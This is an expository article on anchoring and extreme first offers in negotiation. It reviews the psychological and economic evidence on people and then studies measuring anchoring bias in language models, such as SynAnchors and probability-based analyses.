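# Anchoring and extreme opening offers in negotiation by language models

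## Opening offers and the anchoring effect in people

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates and decisions to end up close to a number they saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It matters a good deal in negotiation, because somebody nearly always has to name a figure first. Anchoring is now also a concern for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people can have a model buy, sell or settle on their behalf. A model that moves towards the other side's first figure because of anchoring costs its user money, and the user may never notice. Researchers who test models for anchoring borrow most of their vocabulary and many of their experiments from earlier work on people.

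### The terms of a sale

Suppose Ana is selling a used camera. A shop has promised her $300 for it, so she shouldn't accept less from anyone else. Ben wants the camera, but a dealer sells one in the same condition for $500, so he shouldn't pay Ana more than that. These two prices are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each should accept. Any price between $300 and $500 leaves both better off than walking away, and these prices make up the *bargaining range*. Normally neither side knows the other's reservation value.

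Suppose Ana asks for $480. This is the *opening offer*, the first price or set of terms that either side names. Ben answers with a *counteroffer* of $340. Ana comes down to $440, Ben goes up to $400, and they agree on $415. Ana gains $115 over the shop's price, and Ben saves $85 on the dealer's. In general, if the seller's reservation value is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The two gains add up to *b* − *s* whatever the price is, so when price is the only issue, one side can gain more only if the other gains less. If Ana had opened at $400 and Ben had answered with $320, they might have agreed on $360, and her lower opening offer would have cost her $55.

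They might also reach an *impasse*, which means the negotiation ends without agreement. Here an impasse would waste the $200 they could have shared, since Ana would go back to the shop and Ben would go to the dealer. But if Ben's dealer were asking only $280, no price would suit them both and an impasse would be the right result. A high rate of deals therefore doesn't prove good bargaining, because a negotiator who always makes a deal will eventually accept a price worse than their limit.

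Ana can also have someone else negotiate for her, such as a nephew, a broker or a language model. She is then the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent represents. The reservation value is still hers, and she bears the loss when the agent concedes too easily.

### How a language-model negotiator is set up

To make a language model negotiate, a developer writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives before the bargaining begins. For the camera, the prompt would give a role (selling a used camera for its owner), a description of the item and a goal (the highest price possible). It would also include the private values, meaning Ana's $300 limit and perhaps a target price, with an instruction not to reveal them, and would explain how to mark a formal offer, how to accept one and how many turns there are. If a model also bargains for Ben, it gets its own prompt, with his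 $500 limit in place of Ana's $300.

The two sides then take turns. On Ana's turn, the software running the exchange gives her model its prompt and the transcript so far, adds the model's reply, and sends the updated transcript to Ben's side. This continues until one side accepts the other's latest offer or the turns run out, though some set-ups also let either side walk away early. Because the model receives the whole transcript at every turn, the opening offer is still in its input, word for word, when it makes its final concession.

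A language model can negotiate against another model, a person, or a simple script that opens at a figure the researcher chooses. The script lets the researcher change the opening offer and hold everything else fixed. In *self-play*, copies of the same model take both sides.

In the simplest version of this set-up, the prompt states the principal's limit as a number, which has no close parallel at a flea market. Real instructions may be vaguer ("get me a decent price for this"), in which case the model has to value the item itself before it can judge any offer. An anchor can then affect both the valuation and the offers that follow from it.

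### The anchoring effect

The standard account of anchoring goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, but had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. The medians differed by 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary numbers on the wheel. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

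Tversky and Kahneman defined anchoring as the phenomenon in which "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values". For bargaining, it helps to distinguish three terms. An *anchor* is a number that someone sees before making a judgement or an offer and that may pull that judgement or offer towards it, whether or not the number is informative. *Anchoring* is a shift towards the anchor that is larger than the information in it justifies. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so the whole shift in that experiment counts as anchoring. The *first-offer effect* is broader and covers any change in counteroffers or final terms that results from a change in the opening offer, whatever the reason. Ana's $480 might raise Ben's counteroffer because he anchors on it, or because he sensibly concludes that the camera is in better shape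 than he had thought.

The wheel is the most famous demonstration of anchoring, but it is probably not the best guide to the effect's usual size. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), covers 2,601 effect sizes and estimates the average effect of high against low anchors at roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, but opening offers are rarely random and usually have some visible connection to the thing on sale. The effect is also smaller when participants have something to gain from accuracy, which does not fit well with the 1974 result on payoffs.

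### Two explanations

The older explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. People start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon, typically at the first value that looks plausible. Say Ben thinks any price from $350 to $450 would be believable for the camera. If he hears $600, he works downwards and stops at about $450. If he hears $250, he works upwards and stops at about $350, a difference of $100 even though he knows the same things about the camera. Tversky and Kahneman supported this account with an arithmetic task in which nobody supplied an anchor. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time to multiply only the first few terms and had to extrapolate from there. The descending group's median was 2,250, the ascending group's was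 512, and the right answer is 40,320. Both groups fell far short, and the group with the smaller running total fell further. The account doesn't explain why people stop early. Laziness and uncertainty are the usual suggestions, but the effect also occurs among people who know the subject and care about the answer, and in tasks that call for no adjustment.

*Selective accessibility* explains anchoring by what comes to mind before a person makes an estimate. A person who considers whether the anchor could be right looks for facts that would fit it, and those facts remain easy to recall when making the estimate, even if the person has rejected the anchor. Ben thinks of the spotless lens and the spare battery when he hears $600, and of the scratched casing when he hears $250. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from HBS Working Knowledge, describes how a low anchor directed car mechanics'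 attention to worn belts and an ailing clutch and away from the car's low mileage. The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, who developed the theory, tested it against a simpler one, in which any number a person has in mind pulls any estimate toward it. They asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked some of them to estimate its height and others its width. The anchor affected estimates of height much more than estimates of width. Its effect therefore depends on what the number refers to, which is consistent with the idea that anchors bring relevant facts to mind.

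The two accounts predict much the same prices, so final prices alone can't distinguish between them. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between them by measuring eight proposed mechanisms directly. They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,052 participants who negotiated a single issue and one with 1,069 who negotiated several. Selective accessibility mediated the effect of the first offer's size on counteroffers. This is better evidence than the field had before, since only 11 of the 90 earlier studies they collected had measured any mechanism. They also found that the mechanisms changed as the negotiation became more complex, so the result may not apply to every kind of bargaining.

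### Valuing a house

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested anchoring outside the laboratory in a 1987 study, which Scott Plous describes in his textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. They invited estate agents to tour a house for sale in Tucson, Arizona, and gave each a ten-page packet of the information that agents normally use, including the standard summary sheet, listings for other properties in the neighbourhood and details of recent sales nearby. Everyone who visited a given house got the same packet except for the listing price, which was 11 to 12 per cent below the house's independently appraised value, 4 per cent below, 4 per cent above, or 11 to 12 per cent above. After twenty minutes looking round, the agents gave four estimates: what the house would be appraised at, what price to advertise, what a buyer could reasonably pay, and the lowest offer they would accept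 as the seller. The table shows the average appraisal estimate and the average lowest acceptable offer for a house with an appraised value of $135,000. The other two estimates also rose with the listing price.

| Listing price in the packet | Agents' estimate of the appraised value | Lowest offer the agent would accept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
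| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

From the top row to the bottom, the listing price rises by $30,000 and the agents' own valuation by $14,550, nearly half as much. Most of the increase in valuation comes between the first and second rows, and the valuation falls slightly between the second and third. The average of "half the anchor" hides this unevenness, and a study with only two listing prices could have reported a very large effect or none, depending on which two it used.

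The last column bears most directly on bargaining, because the lowest offer an agent would take as the seller is a reservation value, and it moved by more than $12,000. In the camera sale, the limits came from the shop and the dealer and stayed fixed during the negotiation. The estate agents had to estimate the limit themselves, and the listing price shifted their estimates before any negotiation had started.

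Most of these agents had sold property for several years, but only about one in ten named the listing price among the top three considerations behind their estimates. Plous allows that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on it, but thinks many were probably unaware of its influence. Either way, negotiators' own accounts are a poor guide to what influenced them. A listing price usually carries some information about a house, so part of its effect on the agents' estimates may have been reasonable.

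### Who names the first price

A negotiated price, unlike an estimate, requires the agreement of someone with opposing interests. Galinsky and Mussweiler, in *First offers as anchors* (2001), ran three experiments on price negotiations. In all three, whichever party made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and the first offers strongly predicted the final prices.

They also found that the advantage disappeared when the person who received the first offer concentrated on information inconsistent with that offer. In one experiment, recipients thought about the opponent's alternatives to a deal, and in another, about the opponent's reservation price. In the camera sale, Ben would hear $480 and ask himself what Ana would do if he left. She would go to a shop that pays $300, and with that in mind, $480 no longer looks like a natural place to start. The result fits selective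 accessibility well. If an anchor works by bringing one set of facts to mind, deliberately recalling the opposite set should weaken it.

Single experiments like these often have small samples and novice negotiators. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* was the first attempt to pool their results. They searched the literature up to the spring of 2004 for simulated negotiations that reported a relationship between an anchor and the negotiated outcome, and left out surveys in which people only said how they would respond. In nearly all the studies people bargained face to face, but in two they exchanged written offers, which is closer to how a language model bargains. For each study, Orr and Guthrie took the correlation between the starting figure and the final terms, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two move together. They concluded that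 anchoring has a powerful influence on what negotiators agree. They had expected the effect to be weaker among people with more experience or better information about the item, but found only partial support for either idea.

Studies differed in what they counted as an anchor. In one that Orr and Guthrie describe, business students negotiated over a used truck, and the buyers were told beforehand that another purchaser would pay the seller $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000. All the pairs reached a deal, at average prices of $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 respectively. The price rose by about a third as much as the tip did, but the tip was a claim about the seller's alternatives, which a careful buyer would have wanted to know about, rather than an opening offer. Petrowsky and colleagues criticize the older meta-analysis because some of its 19 effects came from anchors unrelated to first offers and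 because it looked only at sale prices.

Their own meta-analysis is now the better basis for comparing models with people. It covers 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants, and excludes anchors from outside the negotiation, such as random numbers and third-party estimates. The correlation between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement is 0.62, so differences in first offers statistically account for 38 per cent of the variation in agreement values. This relationship can't be read as purely causal, because people chose their own opening offers in these negotiations, and a seller with a strong alternative may both open higher and hold out for more.

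The experiments that assigned an ambitious or a moderate opening avoid this problem, and in them the ambitious opening improved the agreement by 1.14 standard deviations on average. Going first, whatever the offer, improved the agreement by 0.42, but less dependably. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that the true advantage of going first ranges from −0.32 to 1.16 across settings, so in some negotiations the first mover does worse. All these effects shrank as the number and variety of issues grew. They were also measured only in negotiations that ended in a deal, and ambitious openings led to more impasses.

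An opening offer can also change what the recipient hopes to get. In an experiment that Orr and Guthrie recount, Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked students to imagine a dispute with the seller of a defective car. The students first heard a settlement offer of either $2,000 or $10,000, and then all of them received the same final offer of $12,000. Those who had first heard $2,000 were more likely to accept, because they expected little and $12,000 looked generous. The effect was on acceptance, so it would not appear in a record of prices alone.

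De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, tested whether people resist a number more when it comes from an opponent than when it is random. Sellers saw a number and then made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The number came from a random device, from the buyer, or from a third person who shared the buyer's interests and in some cases had no private information to reveal. The sellers' offers moved towards the number to a similar degree in every condition, so knowing that it came from someone who wanted a low price gave them no detectable protection. The sellers who moved most also tended to anchor most in a separate estimation task that involved no bargaining, which suggests that susceptibility to anchors is partly a stable trait.

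## When following an opening offer is reasonable and when it is an error

If Ana had asked for $600 instead of $480, Ben might have countered with $380 instead of $340. A higher opening offer can bring a higher counteroffer for three reasons. Ben may have learned something about the camera or about Ana from the figure. He may be following a convention, such as meeting in the middle, without having changed his mind about either. Or the $600 may have shifted his estimate of what the camera is worth, or of what Ana would accept, further than the evidence warrants.

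Only the last of these is anchoring. Following the convention involves no mistaken belief, though it can cost Ben just as much. If the figure was informative, Ben would be wrong to ignore it. The same $380 appears in the transcript in every case, so telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of what Ben believed and what he had good reason to believe.

### What a buyer can learn from an asking price

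Carla wants to buy a second-hand bicycle and resell it on the open market. Based on similar sales, she estimates its market value at $500, with a standard deviation of $50, so she thinks there is about a two in three chance that the true value is between $450 and $550. She also knows that sellers in this market ask, on average, $100 more than a bicycle is worth. Their asking prices vary around that average with a standard deviation of $100, because some sellers are greedy and others are badly informed.

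The seller asks $700. Carla takes off the usual $100, so the ask implies a value of $600. She now has two estimates, her own $500 and the $600 from the ask, and she should give more weight to the more reliable one. If both kinds of uncertainty follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the ask a weight of

50² / (50² + 100²) = 2,500 / 12,500 = 0.2

and her new estimate is 500 + 0.2 × (600 − 500) = $520. Each extra dollar on the ask should therefore raise her estimate by 20 cents. Suppose she comes away thinking the bicycle is worth $560. Then $20 of the $60 shift is learning and the other $40 is anchoring. If she stays at $500, she has thrown away evidence, and her estimate is $20 too low.

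The right weight depends on how much the buyer already knew. A specialist whose own estimate has a standard deviation of $20 should give the same ask a weight of about 0.04 and move to $504. A newcomer with a standard deviation of $100 should give it a weight of one half and move to $550. A $50 shift is therefore reasonable for the newcomer, but nearly all of it would be anchoring if the specialist made it. Similarly, we can't judge much from how far a language model moved unless we know how much information it had before the offer.

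Now suppose the seller draws the $700 out of a hat while Carla watches. As with the wheel of fortune, the right weight for the number is zero, and any shift from $500 is anchoring. Researchers like random numbers because they know the correct response without working out anyone's standard deviations. But Carla has to know the number is random. If she takes it for an ordinary ask, moving to $520 is still reasonable.

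### When the limit should not move

Carla's estimate of the market value matters because she plans to sell the bicycle on the market. Suppose instead that a customer has signed a contract to buy it from her for $550. Her reservation value is then exactly $550. Economists call this a *private value* because it depends on her own circumstances and not on what other people would pay. An ask of $700 has no bearing on it, even if the seller chose the figure carefully.

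The high ask can reasonably change her counteroffer, however, because that also depends on what she thinks the seller will accept. Suppose she can make one final offer and believes the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $500. If she offers *p*, she gains 550 − *p* with probability (*p* − 300)/200, so her expected gain is largest at $425, halfway between $300 and $550. If the high ask convinces her that the seller's lowest price is somewhere from $400 to $600, the same calculation gives $475. Her offer rises by $50, though her limit is still $550. If she still offered $425, her expected gain under her new beliefs would be about $16, compared with $28 at $475.

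People do seem to draw such conclusions about the other side. Petrowsky and colleagues point out that an ambitious first offer can signal confidence, and that recipients may infer from it that the other party has good alternatives. In *Tandem Anchoring*, Ames and Mason studied offers that name a range, such as "$400 to $440", and found evidence that recipients can take both ends as signals of a reservation price. Carla may draw the wrong conclusion about her seller and pay more than she needed to, but she has no reason to pay more than $550, whatever she concludes about the seller.

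A language model whose prompt states the principal's limit as a number is like Carla with her contract. A model told only to get a decent price is more like Carla without one, and may reasonably revise its idea of a decent price after seeing the asking price. A model can also give way on a stated limit. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model since replaced, bargain over an item. In early runs, the agents tended to compromise on their minimum or maximum price and sometimes treated it as a target. The researchers almost eliminated this by repeating in the prompt that the limit was absolute. Breaching a limit is certainly an error, but it isn't necessarily an anchoring error, because an agent can give way without anchoring on anything.

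### Meeting in the middle

Suppose Carla, who still has her contract at $550, always opens at $400 and meets the seller halfway. If he asks $600, they settle at $500 and she gains $50. If he asks $800, they settle at $600 and she loses $50. Each extra dollar on the ask costs her 50 cents, two and a half times what her estimate would have moved in the market case. Yet nothing is wrong with her beliefs about the bicycle, the contract or the seller, which are the same in both cases, and if asked privately she would say each time that the bicycle was worth $550 to her.

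Better valuation therefore won't help her. Checking every offer against her limit will prevent a loss, but it won't get her a good price. After an ask of $690, halving the gap brings her to $545, which is within her limit but leaves her a gain of only $5.

Splitting the difference is common in real markets. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, collected complete sequences of offers from seven settings: wholesale used cars, insurance claims, a Spanish television game show, auto rickshaw rides in India, housing, international tariffs and eBay. In every setting, counteroffers bunched at the exact midpoint between the two most recent offers. The share at the midpoint ranged from 4 per cent for insurance claims to 19 per cent for rickshaw rides. Most counteroffers therefore fell elsewhere, but a smooth pattern of haggling would not produce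 such a spike.

In five of the seven settings, the other side was also clearly more likely to accept an exact midpoint than the general trend in acceptances would suggest, by 7 to 22 percentage points. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that on eBay an offer slightly more generous than an even split is less likely to succeed than the even split itself. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, the published version of the seven-market study, add that the other side is less likely to walk away from an even split. People chose which offers to make, so part of the difference may come from the sort of people who offer even splits. Still, splitting the difference may be an effective strategy.

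The midpoint between two offers can differ from the midpoint of the bargaining range. When Ana asks $480 and Ben answers $340, the middle is $410, close to the true middle of their range at $400. If Ana had asked $640 and Ben had still answered $340, the middle would be $490, and Ben would get $10 of the $200 they had to share. Both might still think that price fair. Keniston and colleagues suggest an explanation. When Ben turns down $480, Ana can't rule out that the camera is worth that much to him, but if it were worth more, he might well have accepted. The same reasoning applies to Ben when Ana turns down $340. Since neither can see the real bargaining range, they treat the gap between the two rejected offers as the range and split it.

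How much the opening offer matters depends on how the halving proceeds. If both sides keep splitting the difference, starting from a first offer *x*₁ and a reply *x*₂, the offers close in on

*x*₁/3 + 2*x*₂/3

With Carla's fixed reply of $400, that comes to about $467 after an ask of $600 and $533 after an ask of $800, so she pays a third of the increase, not half. But she might instead offer half of whatever the seller asks. Keniston and colleagues found a cluster of first replies at exactly half the asking price on eBay and in the rickshaw rides. In that case *x*₂ is *x*₁/2 and the price tends towards two-thirds of the ask, regardless of what the bicycle is worth. It would be $400 after an ask of $600 and $800 after an ask of $1,200.

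Backus and Tadelis conclude that anyone who expects the other side to split the difference should open at an extreme. They also find that buyers and sellers on eBay answer large concessions with large concessions. A seller who opens at $800 and drops to $650 gives up nothing he could realistically have got, and may get a real concession in return.

People are partly protected against extreme opening offers because they don't always split the difference. Keniston and colleagues found that negotiators were less likely to propose the midpoint when the first two offers were very far apart. In the insurance cases, injured parties often opened with exorbitant demands, and insurers seldom replied with half. Politeness may also influence counteroffers. Ames and Mason found evidence that a range offer can make an extreme counteroffer seem impolite, which would discourage the recipient from making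 one without changing what they think the item is worth. A language model that splits the difference or avoids counteroffers that might seem impolite can lose its principal's money in the same ways, even if its valuation is sound.

### Do prices that follow first offers prove bias?

It is tempting to go straight from a pattern in prices to a verdict on the agent. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

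1. Final prices are higher when the seller's opening offer is higher.
2. The higher opening offers cause the higher prices.
3. An unbiased agent's prices would not depend on the opening offer.
4. So the agent is biased.

The first two premises hold up among people, at least where researchers assigned the opening offers. The premise about unbiased agents fails. In the market case, Carla correctly raises her estimate from $500 to $520 after an ask of $700, and she may well pay more if her offers rise with it. In the contract case, she splits the difference and pays $100 more after the higher ask, even though her beliefs don't change.

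A higher opening ask can raise the final price even when the buyer ignores the seller's figures. Suppose Carla offers $400 and raises her offer by $25 every turn, whatever the seller asks. The seller lowers his ask by $50 every turn, and accepts her latest offer once his next ask would be equal to or below it. If he opens at $600, they settle at $450. If he opens at $800, he takes longer to come down while she keeps raising her offer, and they settle at $525.

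An advantage from going first isn't good evidence of anchoring either. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard game-theoretic model of haggling, two perfectly rational parties know each other's limits and take turns making offers, and every delay shrinks what they have to share. If each round of delay shrinks the remaining gains by a tenth, whoever proposes first gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. Ana and Ben would agree on $405 if she went first and $395 if he did, not because either is anchored but because the one who answers will accept slightly less to avoid waiting. If Ana opened with an absurdly high figure in this model, Ben would reject it and make the same counteroffer as he would after rejecting any other ask. Deng and colleagues had the seller always go first and, as the model predicts, found that the seller had an advantage when both agents knew each other's limits. When neither agent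 knew the other's limit, there was no strong advantage.

We can repair the argument by narrowing the faulty premise to the true claim that an unbiased agent's estimate will not move further than the information in the opening offer justifies. A record of final prices is then no longer enough to show bias. We also need the agent's estimate and some idea of how informative the opening offer was. The easiest case is an opening offer that the agent knows to be uninformative. If the agent then values the bicycle more highly after $800 than after $600, it has anchored. If its valuation and its view of the other side both stay the same while its offers rise, a convention is the more likely explanation.

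### An opening that costs nothing to make

Real opponents choose their asks in the hope of getting a better price, not at random, so a sensible listener should consider what to infer from them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) discusses messages that are free to send and bind nobody. It considers whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the message only when it is true. In one example, Sally tells an employer that she has high ability. The employer can believe her if she would be miserable in a demanding job that was beyond her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she would make the same claim either way, and the employer learns nothing from it.

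A buyer who insists that a camera is worth only $300 to him looks much like Sally in the second situation, because he wants the seller to believe this whether or not it is true. Carla's calculation for the bicycle has the same weakness. She takes $100 off every ask because sellers usually add $100. A seller who knows this can add $200, and if she starts taking off $200, he can add $300. Her figures describe how sellers behave now, but they offer little protection against a seller who has worked out her method. Farrell and Rabin note that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, which in turn justifies ignoring him.

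When two parties' interests partly coincide, a vague message can be credible even if a precise one can't. Bargainers share an interest in avoiding an impasse when a deal would benefit both. De Haan and Linde observe that a buyer who values the item highly has more to lose if talks break down, and may open higher for that reason. A seller who raises her price after a high opening bid could then be drawing a sound inference about the buyer, which an onlooker could easily mistake for anchoring.

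*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) used millions of eBay negotiations to compare items listed at multiples of $100 with items listed at nearby prices. The round-number items attracted offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Sellers who use round numbers are more willing to deal, and they accept a given discount more often. Buyers also click on round-number listings more often in search results, as they would if they expected a lower price. A buyer who bids less on seeing a round number is therefore responding correctly to a signal that costs the seller almost nothing to send, although earlier researchers had attributed the low offers to psychological bias and advised sellers to avoid round numbers.

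An opening offer also gives some information about the limit of the person making it, because the other side can accept it. If the bicycle seller asks $700 and means it, Carla knows that his lowest acceptable price is no higher than $700. The more extreme his asking price, the less she learns about that limit.

De Haan and Linde designed their experiment to separate these possibilities. Each seller had a production cost between 200 and 600 points, and each buyer could resell the good for a price between 600 and 1,100. Everyone knew the ranges and that every value in them was equally likely, but only the seller knew her cost when she set her price. The chance that the buyer can profitably accept a price *p* of 600 or more is (1,100 − *p*)/500, so a seller with cost *c* maximizes her expected profit by asking for the price halfway between *c* and 1,100, which is 750 if her cost is 400.

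Before naming a price, the seller had to state whether it would be higher or lower than a number between 0 and 1,100. If she could learn nothing from that number, she had no reason to use it in setting her price. She also had no earlier offer of her own from which to split the difference, and her cost was a private value. A random number could therefore affect only her judgement of what price to ask. The table gives the estimated increase in her price for each one-point increase in the number.

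| Who chose the number | What the seller could learn from it | Rise in her price per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| A random device | Nothing | 0.22 |
| The buyer's partner, before seeing the resale price | Nothing | 0.43 |
| The buyer's partner, after seeing the resale price | Possibly the resale price | 0.33 |
| The buyer, after seeing the resale price | Possibly the resale price and how hard he would bargain | 0.31 |

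If sellers had been inferring something from the numbers, the values in the bottom two rows should be larger than in the second. They are slightly smaller, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Sellers also had little to infer, since the numbers sent by buyers and partners who knew the resale price correlated with it at only 0.19 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. The result looks like Farrell and Rabin's meaningless talk, except that the sellers didn't ignore it.

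The case of the uninformed partner gives the clearest evidence that sellers anchor on a number chosen by an adversary, because the seller had no rational reason to follow that number. The experiment is weaker evidence that sellers never draw inferences from an opening. Each row of the table had only about 30 sellers, and the estimated difference between the buyer's number and the random one is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.14, so the experiment could have missed an informational effect as large as the anchoring effect. The participants were also novices who bargained once, and de Haan and Linde suggest that with experience anchoring might weaken and inference become more important.

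Buyers who could send the seller a number earned an average of 39 points, against 35 for buyers in a control group who couldn't, but the difference was not significant. De Haan and Linde conclude that buyers did not, on average, realise how much they could gain from anchoring the seller.

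## How irrelevant numbers shift a model's estimates

Anchoring is easiest to isolate in a language model when there is no opponent and the anchor plainly carries no information. The researcher shows the model a number, asks it to estimate something, and compares the estimates that follow high numbers with those that follow low ones. A habit of compromising can't explain a difference between them, because the model isn't negotiating with anyone.

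Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers. Those answers usually vary because the model picks its words partly at random, so researchers can run a statistical test on even a single question.

### Fjords and slot machines

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 such questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from human examples. People then checked the true answers and tried to remove questions that models could already answer. Sixty questions follow the two steps of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. For example, the model is first asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked to estimate the number. The other forty put an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question, such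 as how many kilograms a pelican weighs.

For each comparison question, the researchers normally collected 100 answers after a high anchor and 100 after a low one. They divided the difference between the two medians by the difference between the two anchors to get the anchoring index. This index is typically 0.4 to 0.6 in people, and it comes to 0.49 for the estate agents in Tucson. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the unrelated numbers, they compared answers with and without the statement, and required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20 per cent. They tested eleven models, eight of which appear here.

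| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
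| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and GPT-4o families, the larger model anchored on fewer questions. Size doesn't explain all the differences, since Mistral-7B-Instruct anchored on 51.1 per cent of questions, well above the other models of about its size. The two reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, had the lowest rates. But Huang and colleagues didn't run either of them with reasoning switched off, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, came within three percentage points of DeepSeek-R1. The lower rates could therefore owe as much to size or training as to reasoning.

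Neither type of question isolates anchoring perfectly. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords normally has a reason for picking that number, and nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise, so a model might reasonably take it as a hint. The slot machine avoids this problem, but the measure used with it counts a change in either direction. If a model guesses 11 kilograms without the slot machine and 8 with it, the question can count as anchored, although a pull towards 114 would have raised the guess. Two guesses from an erratic model will also differ by a fair amount whatever comes before them, so the measure probably overstates anchoring in the tiny models. The rates of 5 to 15 per cent for the three strongest models are the closest in the table to pure anchoring, and they are much lower than the headline rates.

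Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Telling the models to think carefully made both slightly worse, and asking Qwen to refine its answer raised its overall rate from 40 to 48 per cent. The most effective prompt had the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering. It cut Llama's rate from 34.7 to 24.7 per cent, but Qwen's stayed at 40.8. Lou and Sun (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, had similarly little success telling GPT models to ignore the anchor.

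### Probabilities behind the answer

Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. An anchor can shift these probabilities without changing the most likely answer, so counting changed answers may miss part of the effect. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) read the probabilities directly in six small models with public weights, all far behind current systems. The largest was Llama-2-7B, and the others were Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2.

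The prompts copied the wheel-of-fortune experiment. One contained "The spinner stopped at" and a number, then a question about whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and finally a request to guess the percentage. Five questions used the original anchors, 10 and 65, and were then repeated with pairs from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. The original question about African countries served only as a check, since the experiment might have been in the models' training data. Valencia-Clavijo computed the model's probability for every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, and took the weighted average of the answers as the model's estimate.

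In most cases, the higher anchor raised the estimate. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, or about 13 per cent of the gap between the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's participants shifted by 20 points, or 36 per cent of the gap. This is weak evidence that models anchor less than people, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five others, and some models shifted much more on particular questions.

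Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The method splits the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor), runs the model on all 16 combinations of parts, and averages the difference that adding the anchor makes. By this measure, GPT-Neo-125M's anchor often contributed less when it was high than when it was low, even though the high anchor raised the estimate. These results are compatible because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. It shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, and it can stay the same when the model shifts towards high percentages.

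Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used somewhat larger models and a better control. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and turned each into a multiple-choice question with nine numerical options, including the true value and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length, so the two prompts differed only in whether they contained a number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's probability-weighted average answer fell by 14 per cent of the range of options after a low number and rose by 20 per cent after a high one. The similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved by only 6 and 2 per cent.

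### Why an unsure model moves further

Owusu and Feldman looked for the source of such differences in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026). Post-training is the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. They summarise earlier findings that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

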